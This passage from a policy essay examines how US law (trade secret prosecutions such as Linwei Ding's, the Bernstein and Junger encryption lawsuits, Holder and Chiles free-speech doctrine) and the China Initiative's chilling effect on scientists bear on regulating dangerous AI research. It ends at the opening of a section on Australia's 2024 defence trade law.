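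The evidence that Ding planned to sell a government a supercomputer came months after he took the files, so the jury could only have guessed at what he had in mind while he was uploading them. If he had formed the plan before taking the files, there would be a strong argument that he also intended to benefit the government, since a man who hopes to sell a government a supercomputer surely knows that it will benefit from having one. The muddled scheme may also have helped Ding, because it was poor evidence of a settled purpose. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quoted Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

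The prosecutors were partly to blame for the failure. Ding's lawyer said they could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences" by telling the jury that Ding meant to benefit China when he downloaded the files in December. The ruling shows that prosecutors need evidence of what a person wanted at the moment of the forbidden act, not that purpose is impossible to prove. It also shows that investor pitches and grant applications are weak evidence of purpose, because people write them to please funders.

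A law against building AI for a dangerous purpose would have the same problem. Roth's purpose was easy to establish because a military contract stated it. An AI researcher may start a project out of curiosity, continue it because it wins her a promotion, and think seriously about its dangers only after it works. If a statute punished her for intending harm, prosecutors would have to show what she intended when she ran the experiment.

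On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the size of the fine. Miller (2026) reported $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, while Business Today (2026) reported $25,000 in *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*. The lower figure is somewhat more credible because Miller, writing for a specialist legal news service, attributed it to the judge, but only the written judgment could settle it. Even the higher figure is a tenth of the maximum fine for a single theft count.

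Ding has appealed. In October the State Department also sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing firm that invests in start-ups. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the department used a 2023 law aimed at foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, significant thefts of American trade secrets. The sanctions bar Americans from making significant investments in the five entities. The State Department did not have to convince a jury that anyone intended to help the Chinese government, and it could sanction companies in China that the court in San Francisco could not reach.

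### Dangerous work with no foreigner involved

Now suppose the engineer turns down the job in Shenzhen and stays in San Francisco. She and her colleagues are all US citizens. Their employer asks them to train a model that is far better than Mythos 5 at breaking into computer systems, and they train it without testing whether they can control it.

The May 2025 policy does not apply to her, because she is not training the model for a party headquartered in China or another embargoed country. An order like the one Anthropic received would forbid her to show the model to a foreign colleague but would not stop her from building it. She is also not stealing her employer's secrets, because she is using them for its own project. All three bodies of law depend on who receives or owns the technology, not on how dangerous the work is.

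Trade secret law also applies between American companies. In 2020 a court sentenced Anthony Levandowski to 18 months in prison for taking Google's self-driving car secrets before he became an executive at Uber, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him before he had served any of it. His sentence was longer than Ding's, although no foreign government was involved. But the law protected the secrets because they were Google's property, not because the technology was dangerous. It wouldn't stop engineers from helping Google publish the design of a dangerous system, because an owner can give its own secrets away.

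The Anthropic order came closest to restraining a domestic company, though more or less by accident. The company could not tell Americans from foreigners, so for 18 days almost nobody could use Fable 5, including hundreds of millions of people the order was not meant to affect. Even so, the order restricted access to two finished models and did not forbid anyone to train the next one. If nationality checks become routine, a future order will not have even that accidental effect, because foreign researchers will lose access to the model while their American colleagues keep using it, however dangerous it is.

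## The encryption lawsuits and the limits set by free speech

A law that stopped Americans from building dangerous AI at home would restrict some of what they write, teach and tell each other. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, which limits how far such a law can go. American courts came closest to addressing this problem in the 1990s, when two academics sued over the export rules on encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them.

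These lawsuits roughly established that code is a form of protected speech. The government relaxed its encryption rules itself while the lawsuits were going on, and neither case left behind an appeals court ruling that the rules were unconstitutional. Popular accounts therefore overstate the lawsuits' effect when they say, as they often do, that the lawsuits ended government control of encryption.

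### Four pages of code on the Munitions List

Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to criticize the law. ITAR covered encryption software but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that is hard to reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd because, as Snuffle showed, an encryption system could be built around a hash function. The Ninth Circuit explained in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that Snuffle's source code (the human-readable program text) filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until somebody added a hash function.

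In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish his work. *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed. In August the department answered that his program was a defense article. A year later he asked separately about his academic paper, two program files and two sets of English instructions, and the department replied that all five were defense articles. He believed he could not teach the method, present it at a conference or publish it without a licence. He sued in February 1995. That June, three years after his first request, the department wrote that its decision had not covered the paper.

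Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University. According to EFF, the digital rights group, he complained that the definition of "export" was so vague that it infringed his right to teach encryption to any class with foreign students. He also wanted to post some encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. By then the Commerce Department had taken over export controls on civilian encryption. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley* (1998), Commerce told him that four of his five programs needed a licence, but that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code. The rules restricted code on a floppy disk even if the same code was exempt on paper.

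Both men had asked about the rules first, so the authorities never had to discover what they were doing, and neither faced prosecution. But the Ninth Circuit mentions a criminal investigation of Philip Zimmermann, who had published encryption software online. It also found that some people in the field were censoring themselves. Software vendors, for example, had told the National Research Council that they avoided criticising the licensing process in public because they were at the regulators' mercy.

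### Stopping publication in advance

A prior restraint, such as a court order or a licence requirement, stops someone before they speak, whereas an ordinary criminal law punishes the speaker afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, partly because these restraints let an official silence someone before a judge has properly considered the matter.

The best-known scientific example is *United States v. The Progressive*. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had worked most of it out from unclassified sources and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which can make information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for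 the government. After about six months a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. *Restricted Research*, the part of a draft treaty that would ban teaching and publishing some AI research, notes that because the case was dropped, the Supreme Court lost a chance to rule on this "born secret" doctrine.

The case shows that a judge may block a technical article, but it is a weak precedent because no appeals court ruled on the order. The usual test is also very hard to meet, because the government must prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. The government did not argue that Bernstein's program met that test.

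### What the courts decided

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* follows Bernstein's case to its end. Together with the opinions in both lawsuits, it gives this sequence:

| Date | Court | Ruling | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1996 | Federal trial court, California (Bernstein) | Source code is speech, so the lawsuit can proceed | An early ruling that binds no other court |
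| December 1996 | Same court | ITAR's licensing of encryption software is an unconstitutional prior restraint | The government had just moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's rules |
| August 1997 | Same court | The Commerce rules are unconstitutional too, and the government may not enforce them against Bernstein's program | The judge suspended her order during the appeal |
| July 1998 | Federal trial court, Ohio (Junger) | Encryption code is mainly functional, and the Commerce rules are valid | The Sixth Circuit reversed it |
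| May 1999 | Ninth Circuit (Bernstein) | The August 1997 ruling was right, by two votes to one | The Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 |
| April 2000 | Sixth Circuit (Junger) | The First Amendment protects source code | The trial court had to reconsider the case under new rules |
| 2003 | Federal trial court, California (Bernstein) | The case is dismissed, with no decision on whether the new rules are constitutional | It ended the lawsuit |

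When people say Bernstein won, they usually mean the Ninth Circuit's 1999 opinion, which was narrower than its reputation suggests. The judges objected to three features of the licensing system. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests", with no more specific test. They had 90 days to decide, but could refer a case to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

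A government could fix all three problems with precise criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. The Ninth Circuit did add, in passing, that efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas, as opposed to products, "would appear to strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". But Judge Bright, one of the two judges in the majority, wrote separately that he saw merit in the dissent, which compared source code to a tool for building an encryption machine.

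The government asked for a rehearing in June 1999. That September a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges agreed, and the order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the earlier opinion. The rehearing never took place. The withdrawn opinion is not binding, although a lawyer can still point to its reasoning.

In Junger's case, Judge Gwin of the Ohio trial court reasoned that a recipe only tells a cook what to do, while source code does the job it describes, and he concluded that the code was therefore unprotected. The Sixth Circuit disagreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges also wrote that courts should consider what code does when they decide how far the government may regulate it, and that national security can outweigh free speech.

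The court pointed to intermediate scrutiny, a fairly lenient test that requires the government to show, among other things, that the harms are real and that its rule would reduce them in a "direct and material way". It did not apply the test to Junger's programs. The same court upheld Roth's convictions eleven years later, so its protection for code evidently did not rule out export prosecutions of academics.

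### Relaxed by policy

The government changed the encryption rules each time the courts came close to a final ruling. In late 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption out of ITAR. In January 2000, while the Ninth Circuit's rehearing was pending, Commerce loosened its controls on publicly available source code. The Ninth Circuit then sent Bernstein's case back to the trial court. According to the Sixth Circuit, the amended rules still required a licence, with some exceptions, to export encryption items anywhere but Canada.

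Bernstein continued his lawsuit because people who published source code online still had to notify the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency. At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer said officials did not want researchers "sending us an e-mail every time they change something in an algorithm". *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) quotes that assurance and the judge's conclusion that Bernstein could return to court if the government ever made "a concrete threat of enforcement" against him. The Clearinghouse dates the case's dismissal to July 2003, while *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* (McCullagh, 2003) reported it that October.

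The lawsuits probably still helped. According to McCullagh, people credited them with forcing the government to scale back its controls. The government also had a commercial reason to do so, because online trade needed strong encryption. But it gave up most of its controls by choice, and a government that feared AI more than encryption might keep defending its rules in court.

### Publishing, teaching and helping

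In a July 1996 letter, the State Department said Bernstein could publish or teach his English instructions without a licence. He would need one if his purpose was to help a foreign person operate encryption software, even if the words were identical.

American law often treats publishing a method differently from giving someone tailored help. Someone who publishes a method offers it to everyone and usually doesn't know who will use it, while someone who gives tailored help knows the recipient, answers their questions and becomes part of their project. For example, a person who writes a book about locks is in a different position from one who stands beside a burglar and explains how to open a particular safe. The adviser can go to prison even if she only talks, because courts treat her words as part of the crime.

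Teaching falls between publication and consulting. A university course on machine learning is close to publication, even with foreign students in the room, because the teacher is explaining general knowledge to whoever enrols. A private course for one laboratory's engineers, built around the faults in their latest training run, is close to consulting. A statute that bans "teaching" would cover both, but a court would probably treat them differently.

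### Teaching peaceful skills to a banned group

The strongest precedent for restricting help of this kind is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law makes it a crime to give "material support" to foreign organisations that the State Department lists as terrorist. Support includes training in a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge, and expert advice based on scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge.

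The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights group, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The party was an armed group fighting the Turkish state, and the United States had designated it a foreign terrorist organization. The Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the federal ban on material support for such organizations, even as applied to those lessons.

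The Court rejected the government's argument that it was regulating conduct, because whether the Americans broke the law depended on what they said to the group. It still ruled for the government, reasoning that peaceful help could free a group's other resources for violence, make the group look more legitimate and damage relations with allies such as Turkey. Prosecutors did not have to show that any particular lesson would lead to an attack, or that the teacher wanted one. They only had to show that she knew the group was on the list or that it engaged in terrorism.

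*Holder* is more useful to a regulator of researchers than the encryption cases, because the Supreme Court decided it and upheld a ban on pure instruction. That ban is also a possible model for new ones. The government names the recipients in advance, so a teacher can check the list, and the ban covers only work done for a listed group or in coordination with it. Anyone may still write independently in the group's favour.

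The Court also limited its ruling. It did not say that Congress could ban the same help to domestic organisations, and it gave the government's judgment unusual weight because the case concerned national security and foreign affairs. A ban on advising a listed military AI laboratory in China would look quite similar to the ban in that case, but a ban on advising a start-up in San Francisco would not.

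### A licensed counsellor's right to speak

A state might instead try to control AI research through professional licences. The Supreme Court made this harder in March 2026, in a case about therapy. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, argued that the ban violated her right to free speech. Colorado answered that it was regulating a treatment.

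In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Chiles, a counsellor. They held that calling her words a treatment did not turn them into conduct, and that the law favoured one viewpoint because it let counsellors support a client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to avoid one. The lower courts had asked only whether the law was reasonable, so the justices sent the case back for a much stricter review. They left alone the ban on physical treatments, which Chiles had not challenged.

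A restriction on speech because of its subject normally has to pass strict scrutiny, and few do, because the government must prove the restriction is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. The U.S. Supreme Court cited *Holder* as an example of this rule. That makes *Holder* more useful to regulators, because the ban on training terrorist groups is one of the few restrictions that survived.

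*Chiles* does not prevent a state from licensing AI researchers. The majority noted that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession, and a state could probably require an engineer to pass an examination before she runs a very large training run. It could also require her to give clients plain facts, such as the results of safety tests, when she sells them a service. But it could not use the licence to control her opinions. Courts would almost certainly strike down a rule that let licensed researchers tell clients that a system was dangerous but not that it was safe.

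Malpractice law also survives free speech challenges, because a patient who sues must prove that bad advice caused an injury. That requirement protects speech, but it also means nobody can sue until the harm has happened, which makes malpractice law a poor safeguard against a catastrophe.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that it dramatically shrinks the authority of professions to set norms for the advice their members give. Chemerinsky (2026), in *Conversion therapy and professional speech*, warns that it could endanger countless other rules. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, took a narrower view. She agreed that Colorado's law favoured one viewpoint, but wrote that a rule restricting a subject without favouring a viewpoint would be a "different and more difficult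 question". A ban on advising anyone how to train models above a certain size would be that kind of rule, because it would apply regardless of the adviser's views on AI.

### Four things an AI researcher might do

The engineer described earlier, who can train a model with a tenth of the usual chips, has a method that the government might want to keep from spreading.

If she posts a paper describing the method, a court would probably protect her. Her readers could do no harm until they had found chips and data and trained a model, so the government would struggle to prove direct and immediate damage. A law that punished her afterwards would avoid the special rules on prior restraint, but it would still single out her paper because of its subject. Lawyers disagree most about extreme cases, such as a paper that gave a small group nearly everything it needed to build a catastrophic weapon. The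 government's position would be stronger if she had once worked for it under a secrecy agreement. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review.

If she releases the code, the government has a better chance of defending a restriction, though the outcome is uncertain. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, she has a right to publish source code, but a judge may consider that anyone can download and run it within minutes. The government would still have to show that the restriction would do some good, which would be difficult if foreign laboratories already knew the method.

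Her case would be weaker if she released a trained model's weights. The Ninth Circuit protected source code because people write it for other people to read, and it expressly gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Nobody reads weights the way a programmer reads source code, but researchers study them to learn how models work, and some lawyers argue that publishing them is therefore scientific communication.

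If she advises one laboratory, the answer depends on the laboratory and what it is doing. A court would probably let the government forbid her to help a foreign laboratory that it had publicly listed as a military threat. The May 2025 policy on AI training also covers only help for certain foreign recipients. Some lawyers would object that *Holder* concerned terrorists and that courts should not extend it to every commercial rival of the United States.

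In the United States, free-speech protection for an engineer's advice depends largely on whether the training she advises on is legal. Colorado's case was weaker because Chiles's clients could legally do everything she wanted to discuss with them. If Congress made it a crime to train a certain class of model without a licence, an engineer who knowingly advised a laboratory on how to carry out an unlicensed run would be helping it commit that crime, and her advice would lose most of its protection. If the training were legal and only the advice were forbidden, she would have a strong defence.

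The state has its best chance of restricting a researcher when she writes training code as an employee. Her code goes to her employer's computers and has no public audience. A law against running unlicensed training would apply whatever her code expressed, much as a ban on outdoor fires applies to someone who burns a flag in protest. In *Chiles*, the U.S. Supreme Court used the fire ban as an example of a law that does not need strict scrutiny.

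A law could still cause trouble if its wording restricts a subject, such as writing code that makes training more efficient, rather than an act, such as training a model above a certain size without a licence. A ban on writing such code would also cover a student's homework. Some scholars argue that experiments themselves deserve protection, because a scientist who cannot run an experiment has no result to publish. The Supreme Court has never settled that question, and the answer could decide whether a state may restrict the small experiments that lead to new training methods.

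## How the China Initiative changed scientists' behaviour

Bernstein fought the encryption rules in court for eight years. Most scientists who fear the law respond in ways that court records don't show, such as dropping a project, turning down a grant or taking a job abroad. After Roth's conviction there were only anecdotes about such decisions. The China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022, worried so many scientists that researchers could measure the reaction.

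### The charges and how they ended

Through the China Initiative, the Department of Justice wanted to catch people who stole trade secrets, hacked American companies or spied for China, and to counter covert Chinese influence. The department wrote on its programme page that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state (Department of Justice, 2021). Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, warned that Beijing also relied on "non-traditional collectors" such as researchers and graduate students, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021).

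But prosecutors rarely charged academics with spying. Law360's *'Overheated'* counted nearly two dozen academics under indictment, the vast majority for errors on government paperwork or alleged false statements to investigators. Scientists who apply for federal grants generally have to disclose their other funding and jobs, so the agency can check for conflicts of interest and avoid paying twice for the same work. A professor who left out a paid post at a Chinese university could face fraud charges even if all her research was open and she had shared no secrets. Prosecutors had to show she meant to deceive, which is hard when the forms are confusing.

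There is no agreed tally of the results. In a letter to fellow legislators, Chu and Hirono (2025) complain that the department never explained how it decided which cases belonged to the programme. *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, by the advocacy group APA Justice, reports that the department removed several dismissed or acquitted cases from its public list in late 2021. The Los Angeles Times reported department figures to September 2021 of 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and four convictions. APA Justice counted more broadly and listed 24 cases against academics and government scientists, nine of which ended in acquittal or dismissal. One of the nine was the case against Anming Hu, who taught at the University of Tennessee, as Roth had.

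MIT Technology Review found at least 150 defendants in 77 cases across the whole China Initiative by December 2021. The Daily Northwestern (2025) reported that about 75 percent of the cases had not led to a conviction. Some of those cases were presumably still open, so this figure is not a failure rate.

The best-known case to collapse was that of Gang Chen, a professor of nanoengineering at MIT, whom federal agents arrested in January 2021. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), prosecutors alleged that he had accepted $19 million from the Energy Department and other agencies without disclosing his Chinese ties. These allegedly included serving as an "overseas expert" for the Chinese government, sitting on a Chinese university's advisory board and reviewing proposals for China's national science foundation. Prosecutors did not charge him with giving China any secrets. MIT paid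 for his defence, and within about a week close to 200 people had signed a colleague's letter supporting him, The Wire China reported. On 20 January 2022 a judge dismissed every charge after prosecutors concluded that they could not sustain them, according to Thomas, writing for the American Institute of Physics.

A month later Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, ended the programme. WFDD (2022) reported that he still considered the Chinese government a significant threat but said the initiative was "not the right approach". Prosecutors would now weigh the evidence of intent, the importance of an omission, and its connection to national or economic security.

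### The case for the programme

Several of the initiative's guilty verdicts involved clear economic espionage or technology theft, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022). Wray told Congress in April 2021 that the FBI had about 2,000 open economic espionage cases that led back to the Chinese government. Five days after Olsen's announcement, Grassley (2022), then the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected to it in a letter, calling China "undoubtedly the top source" of espionage investigations.

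Undisclosed ties can also do harm without any spying. The Justice Department argued that academics who hid their work in China deliberately exploited their employers and the agencies that funded them. Some of these cases were serious, and some defendants were not of Chinese descent. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to federal authorities about his ties to China and leaving income from a Chinese university off his tax returns.

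The 80 percent figure is a decent reason for counter-espionage officers to concentrate on China, but it doesn't measure how many scientists steal, and the paperwork cases against academics were not espionage prosecutions. Axios cites a sensible suggestion from Emily Weinstein, an analyst at Georgetown's CSET, that the department should have kept research integrity cases separate from espionage. A university or funding agency can correct a form or suspend a grant without accusing anyone of spying.

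The China Initiative's benefits are much harder to measure than its harms, because no database records thefts that people decided not to attempt. This puts the programme's defenders at a disadvantage in the argument.

### What scientists feared

Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure those costs. They argue in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), which a leading journal published the next year, that the threat of investigation gave Chinese-origin scientists more reason to leave the United States and less reason to apply for federal grants. Part of their evidence is an online survey from December 2021 to March 2022 of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a brief from a Stanford research centre on the Chinese economy, gives these results:

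| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Had considered leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wished to avoid applying for federal grants (among grant holders) | 45% |
| Were afraid of conducting research | 42% |
| Felt unwelcome | 35% |

The most useful result for anyone designing a personal duty comes from the 445 respondents who meant to avoid federal grants. Of these, 84 percent feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, and 65 percent worried that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. They were evidently giving up lawful research money because they didn't trust the government to distinguish a mistake from fraud.

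The percentages may be biased because people chose whether to answer, and frightened people had more reason to fill in a questionnaire about fear. If frightened scientists were twice as likely to respond as the rest, a true share of 56 percent would have produced the reported 72 percent. The bias could also go the other way, since the most anxious may not want to put their fears in writing, and those who had already left were not in the sample. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023) discloses that Xie and Lin chaired a committee of the forum, the advocacy group that ran the survey. The forum had a position on the programme, though that is no reason to discard the survey.

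The China Initiative was only one source of fear. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent cited government investigations and 65 percent cited anti-Asian hate and violence, which had risen during the pandemic. There was no equivalent survey from before 2018 for comparison. Respondents who considered moving did not necessarily move, and 89 percent of the respondents still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

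### Who actually left

Xie's team therefore also looked for departures by searching publication records for authors with Chinese surnames who had started out at an American institution and later gave an address abroad. The number of such moves rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent.

According to Stanford SCCEI, departures increased by 75 percent after the programme began in 2018. If that figure compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 people left in 2018, and annual growth in departures rose from 6 or 7 percent before the programme to about 20 percent afterwards. At the earlier rate, roughly 1,800 people would have left in 2021, about 800 fewer than actually did.

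It is hard to say how many of those 800 left because of the programme. China was investing heavily in science and offering prestige and good pay to people who returned. The pandemic disrupted careers everywhere, and in 2020 the United States began refusing visas to some graduate students with links to China's military universities. The figures are also counts rather than rates, and the number of Chinese scientists in the United States had been growing, so more would have left even if each was no more likely to leave than before. The data also don't distinguish postdoctoral researchers who always meant to go home from professors who fled. Some of these problems could be removed by a comparison with, for example, Indian-born scientists, who also lived through the pandemic but had little to fear from a programme about China.

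### What scientists produced

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) did use a comparison group. It studied a separate campaign that ran alongside the China Initiative. In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign money. By July 2021 the known investigations covered 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and 90 percent involved China. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation.

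Jia and colleagues studied 35,140 senior life scientists in the United States who had published with somebody at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. They compared this group with 78,086 who had published with foreign colleagues but with nobody in China through 2018. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first. The result is the effect of the investigations, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel.

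Recent papers have had less time to collect citations, so citations fell for everybody. In the raw averages, the comparison group's papers from 2019 to 2021 had 42 percent as many yearly citations as its papers from 2015 to 2018. The figure for scientists with Chinese collaborators was 38 percent, about 9 percent lower than if they had kept pace. After adjusting for ethnicity and earlier productivity, Jia and colleagues put the loss at 10.5 percent of citations. The number of papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research, fell by only 2.1 percent. Jia and colleagues can't tell whether the scientists wrote weaker papers or other people became less willing to cite them.

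Scientists who work with foreigners tend to be more productive than those who don't, so it was wise to compare scientists who had Chinese collaborators with scientists who had other foreign collaborators. But the group with Chinese collaborators still started with more than three times as many citations. Anything else that affected only people with ties to China would also look like an effect of the investigations, including China's long border closure and the visa restrictions, which reduced the supply of Chinese students.

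Jia and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the pandemic explains the whole decline. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic. This is stronger evidence for the fall in papers than for the fall in citations, because a paper from 2019 collects most of its citations later. But if the pandemic had caused the fall in citations, papers from 2018 would probably have lost citations too, and they didn't. The losses were also larger in fields that depended more on NIH money, which would be odd if closed borders were the whole explanation.

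They also found that universities with publicly known investigations did no worse than the others. Scientists everywhere may have read the same news and become afraid, in which case investigating 214 people changed the behaviour of tens of thousands. Or something else may have been troubling everyone who worked with China. Interviews with 12 scientists support the first explanation. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had almost completely shut down the laboratory. Others had stopped starting projects with Chinese colleagues because any reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these experiences were.

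I find the evidence for a chilling effect convincing, because the survey and the publication data both suggest one and have different weaknesses. *Pandora's Box* recounts that NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, later acknowledged "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers. The size of the effect is much less certain, and neither team could separate the effects of the Justice Department's programme from those of the NIH investigations.

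### A revival without the name

In September 2025 a House committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package whose accompanying report called ending the China Initiative "deeply irresponsible" and told the Justice Department to set up a successor. Samson's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (2026) reports that Congress dropped that language in January 2026 after civil rights groups objected. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026) credits the removal to a campaign by more than 1,000 professors, researchers and others. A separate House bill, the *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act*, would create a "CCP Initiative" with a strategy for dealing with researchers who transfer technology to China.

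Investigators seem to have acted without waiting for a new programme. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who now defends scientists, described a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers linked to China, most of which had not led to charges (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Agents had searched the homes of some of his clients or stopped them at the border. Clay Zhu, another lawyer, said the authorities had moved from criminal prosecution to less visible civil enforcement (Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). If he is right, counts of indictments now leave out most of what scientists are reacting to.

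Prosecutors have still won some cases. Youhuang Xiang, a researcher at Indiana University, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to smuggling *E. coli* material, and the government deported him to China.

There is little solid evidence yet on how scientists have responded since 2025. John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, told Congress in June 2026 that researchers worldwide were increasingly reluctant to come to the United States. He and the defence lawyers hear mostly from worried people, so their accounts suggest a problem but don't reliably measure its size. Publication data will take longer, because they record a scientist's move only once she publishes from her new address.

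### AI's foreign-born researchers

A large share of the leading AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, many of them in China. The exact share depends on who counts as a leading researcher, and company staff are harder to count than academics. American science as a whole also relies on China for new talent. According to Stanford SCCEI, Chinese students earned about 5,800 of the 34,000 American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, and about 87 percent of Chinese-born graduates between 2005 and 2015 planned to stay in the United States.

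The study closest to AI is *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024), which covers 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States. About half had started after 2018, and the study treats this as a sign that tensions with China had reduced the number of longer-serving professors. But the group had been growing by around 10 percent a year, a rate at which it doubles in roughly seven years, so about half of its members would be recent arrivals even if nobody had left.

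Defenders of tough enforcement also have a stronger argument in AI than in most university science, because the most valuable AI methods are unpublished. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Linwei Ding's theft from Google shows that one employee can copy thousands of pages of unpublished material. Prosecuting thefts like his need not frighten people who do lawful work, but they have reason to worry when investigators treat foreign ties as suspicious in themselves or use forms to trap people.

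If that happened in AI, some researchers would leave the United States. Two-thirds of the Chinese-origin scientists who left in 2021 went to China. Suppose the engineer who can train a model with a tenth of the usual number of chips was born in Shanghai and works in California on a visa. If she goes home because she fears an investigation, she takes her method with her, and the United States can no longer regulate her as a US person. She might achieve less in China, where advanced chips are scarcer, but her method is most useful to a laboratory short of chips. Anyone who wants to slow dangerous AI everywhere, not just in the United States, should count her departure as a loss.

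Other researchers would change jobs without leaving the country. In Xie's survey, engineers and computer scientists were among the most likely to avoid federal grants. A biologist who gives up federal money may have to shrink her laboratory, but a machine-learning professor can often join an AI company that doesn't need grants. Strict duties attached to public funding could therefore move people out of open research and into the companies that regulators worry about most.

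The evidence suggests that frightening researchers is a poor way to slow AI, even for someone who thinks it is advancing too fast. Several years of investigations ruined some careers and coincided with a fall of 2 percent in papers and 10 percent in citations among the most exposed life scientists. A slowdown of that size would hardly delay a dangerous model, and it would not be aimed at dangerous work.

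Safety research might well suffer more than other AI research. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can break into a hospital's network has to try to make it do so, and one who studies deceptive AI may deliberately train a small model to deceive. Both projects look like work that a law on dangerous AI would forbid. A large company has lawyers to tell its staff what is allowed, but a graduate student or a small nonprofit may choose another topic. Jia and colleagues found that less productive scientists lost proportionally more, which fits this worry, although they did not study safety research.

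Scientists would be especially wary of joint safety work with Chinese laboratories, because it combines a sensitive subject with the foreign ties they had already learned to avoid. An exemption for safety research would help only if researchers could tell in advance that it covered them. Because 84 percent feared making mistakes on forms, a simple precaution would be to let people correct honest errors without penalty. Permit systems, such as the one in Australia's 2024 law on sharing sensitive technology, also need this protection because they require researchers to fill in more forms.

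## Australia's 2024 law on sharing sensitive technology

Before March 2025, a researcher in Sydney needed a permit to email controlled missile designs to a colleague in Shanghai, but if he visited her laboratory, she could show him the same designs without one. The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 closed this gap. It makes individuals as well as institutions liable for sharing listed technology with many foreigners inside Australia. The government also published worked examples for researchers and an estimate of the costs, which make it fairly easy to see what the law requires of one person.

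Australia changed its law largely so that Australians could receive American military technology without a licence. In 2021 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed AUKUS, a security partnership. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Impact Analysis Strengthening Australia’s Export Control Framework* (2023), the US Congress was considering a licence exemption for Australians, but only if Australia's controls were comparable to American ones. The department first argued that its existing rules were good enough. American officials disagreed, so Australia wrote its own versions of the American rules on deemed exports and defense services.

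### The new offences

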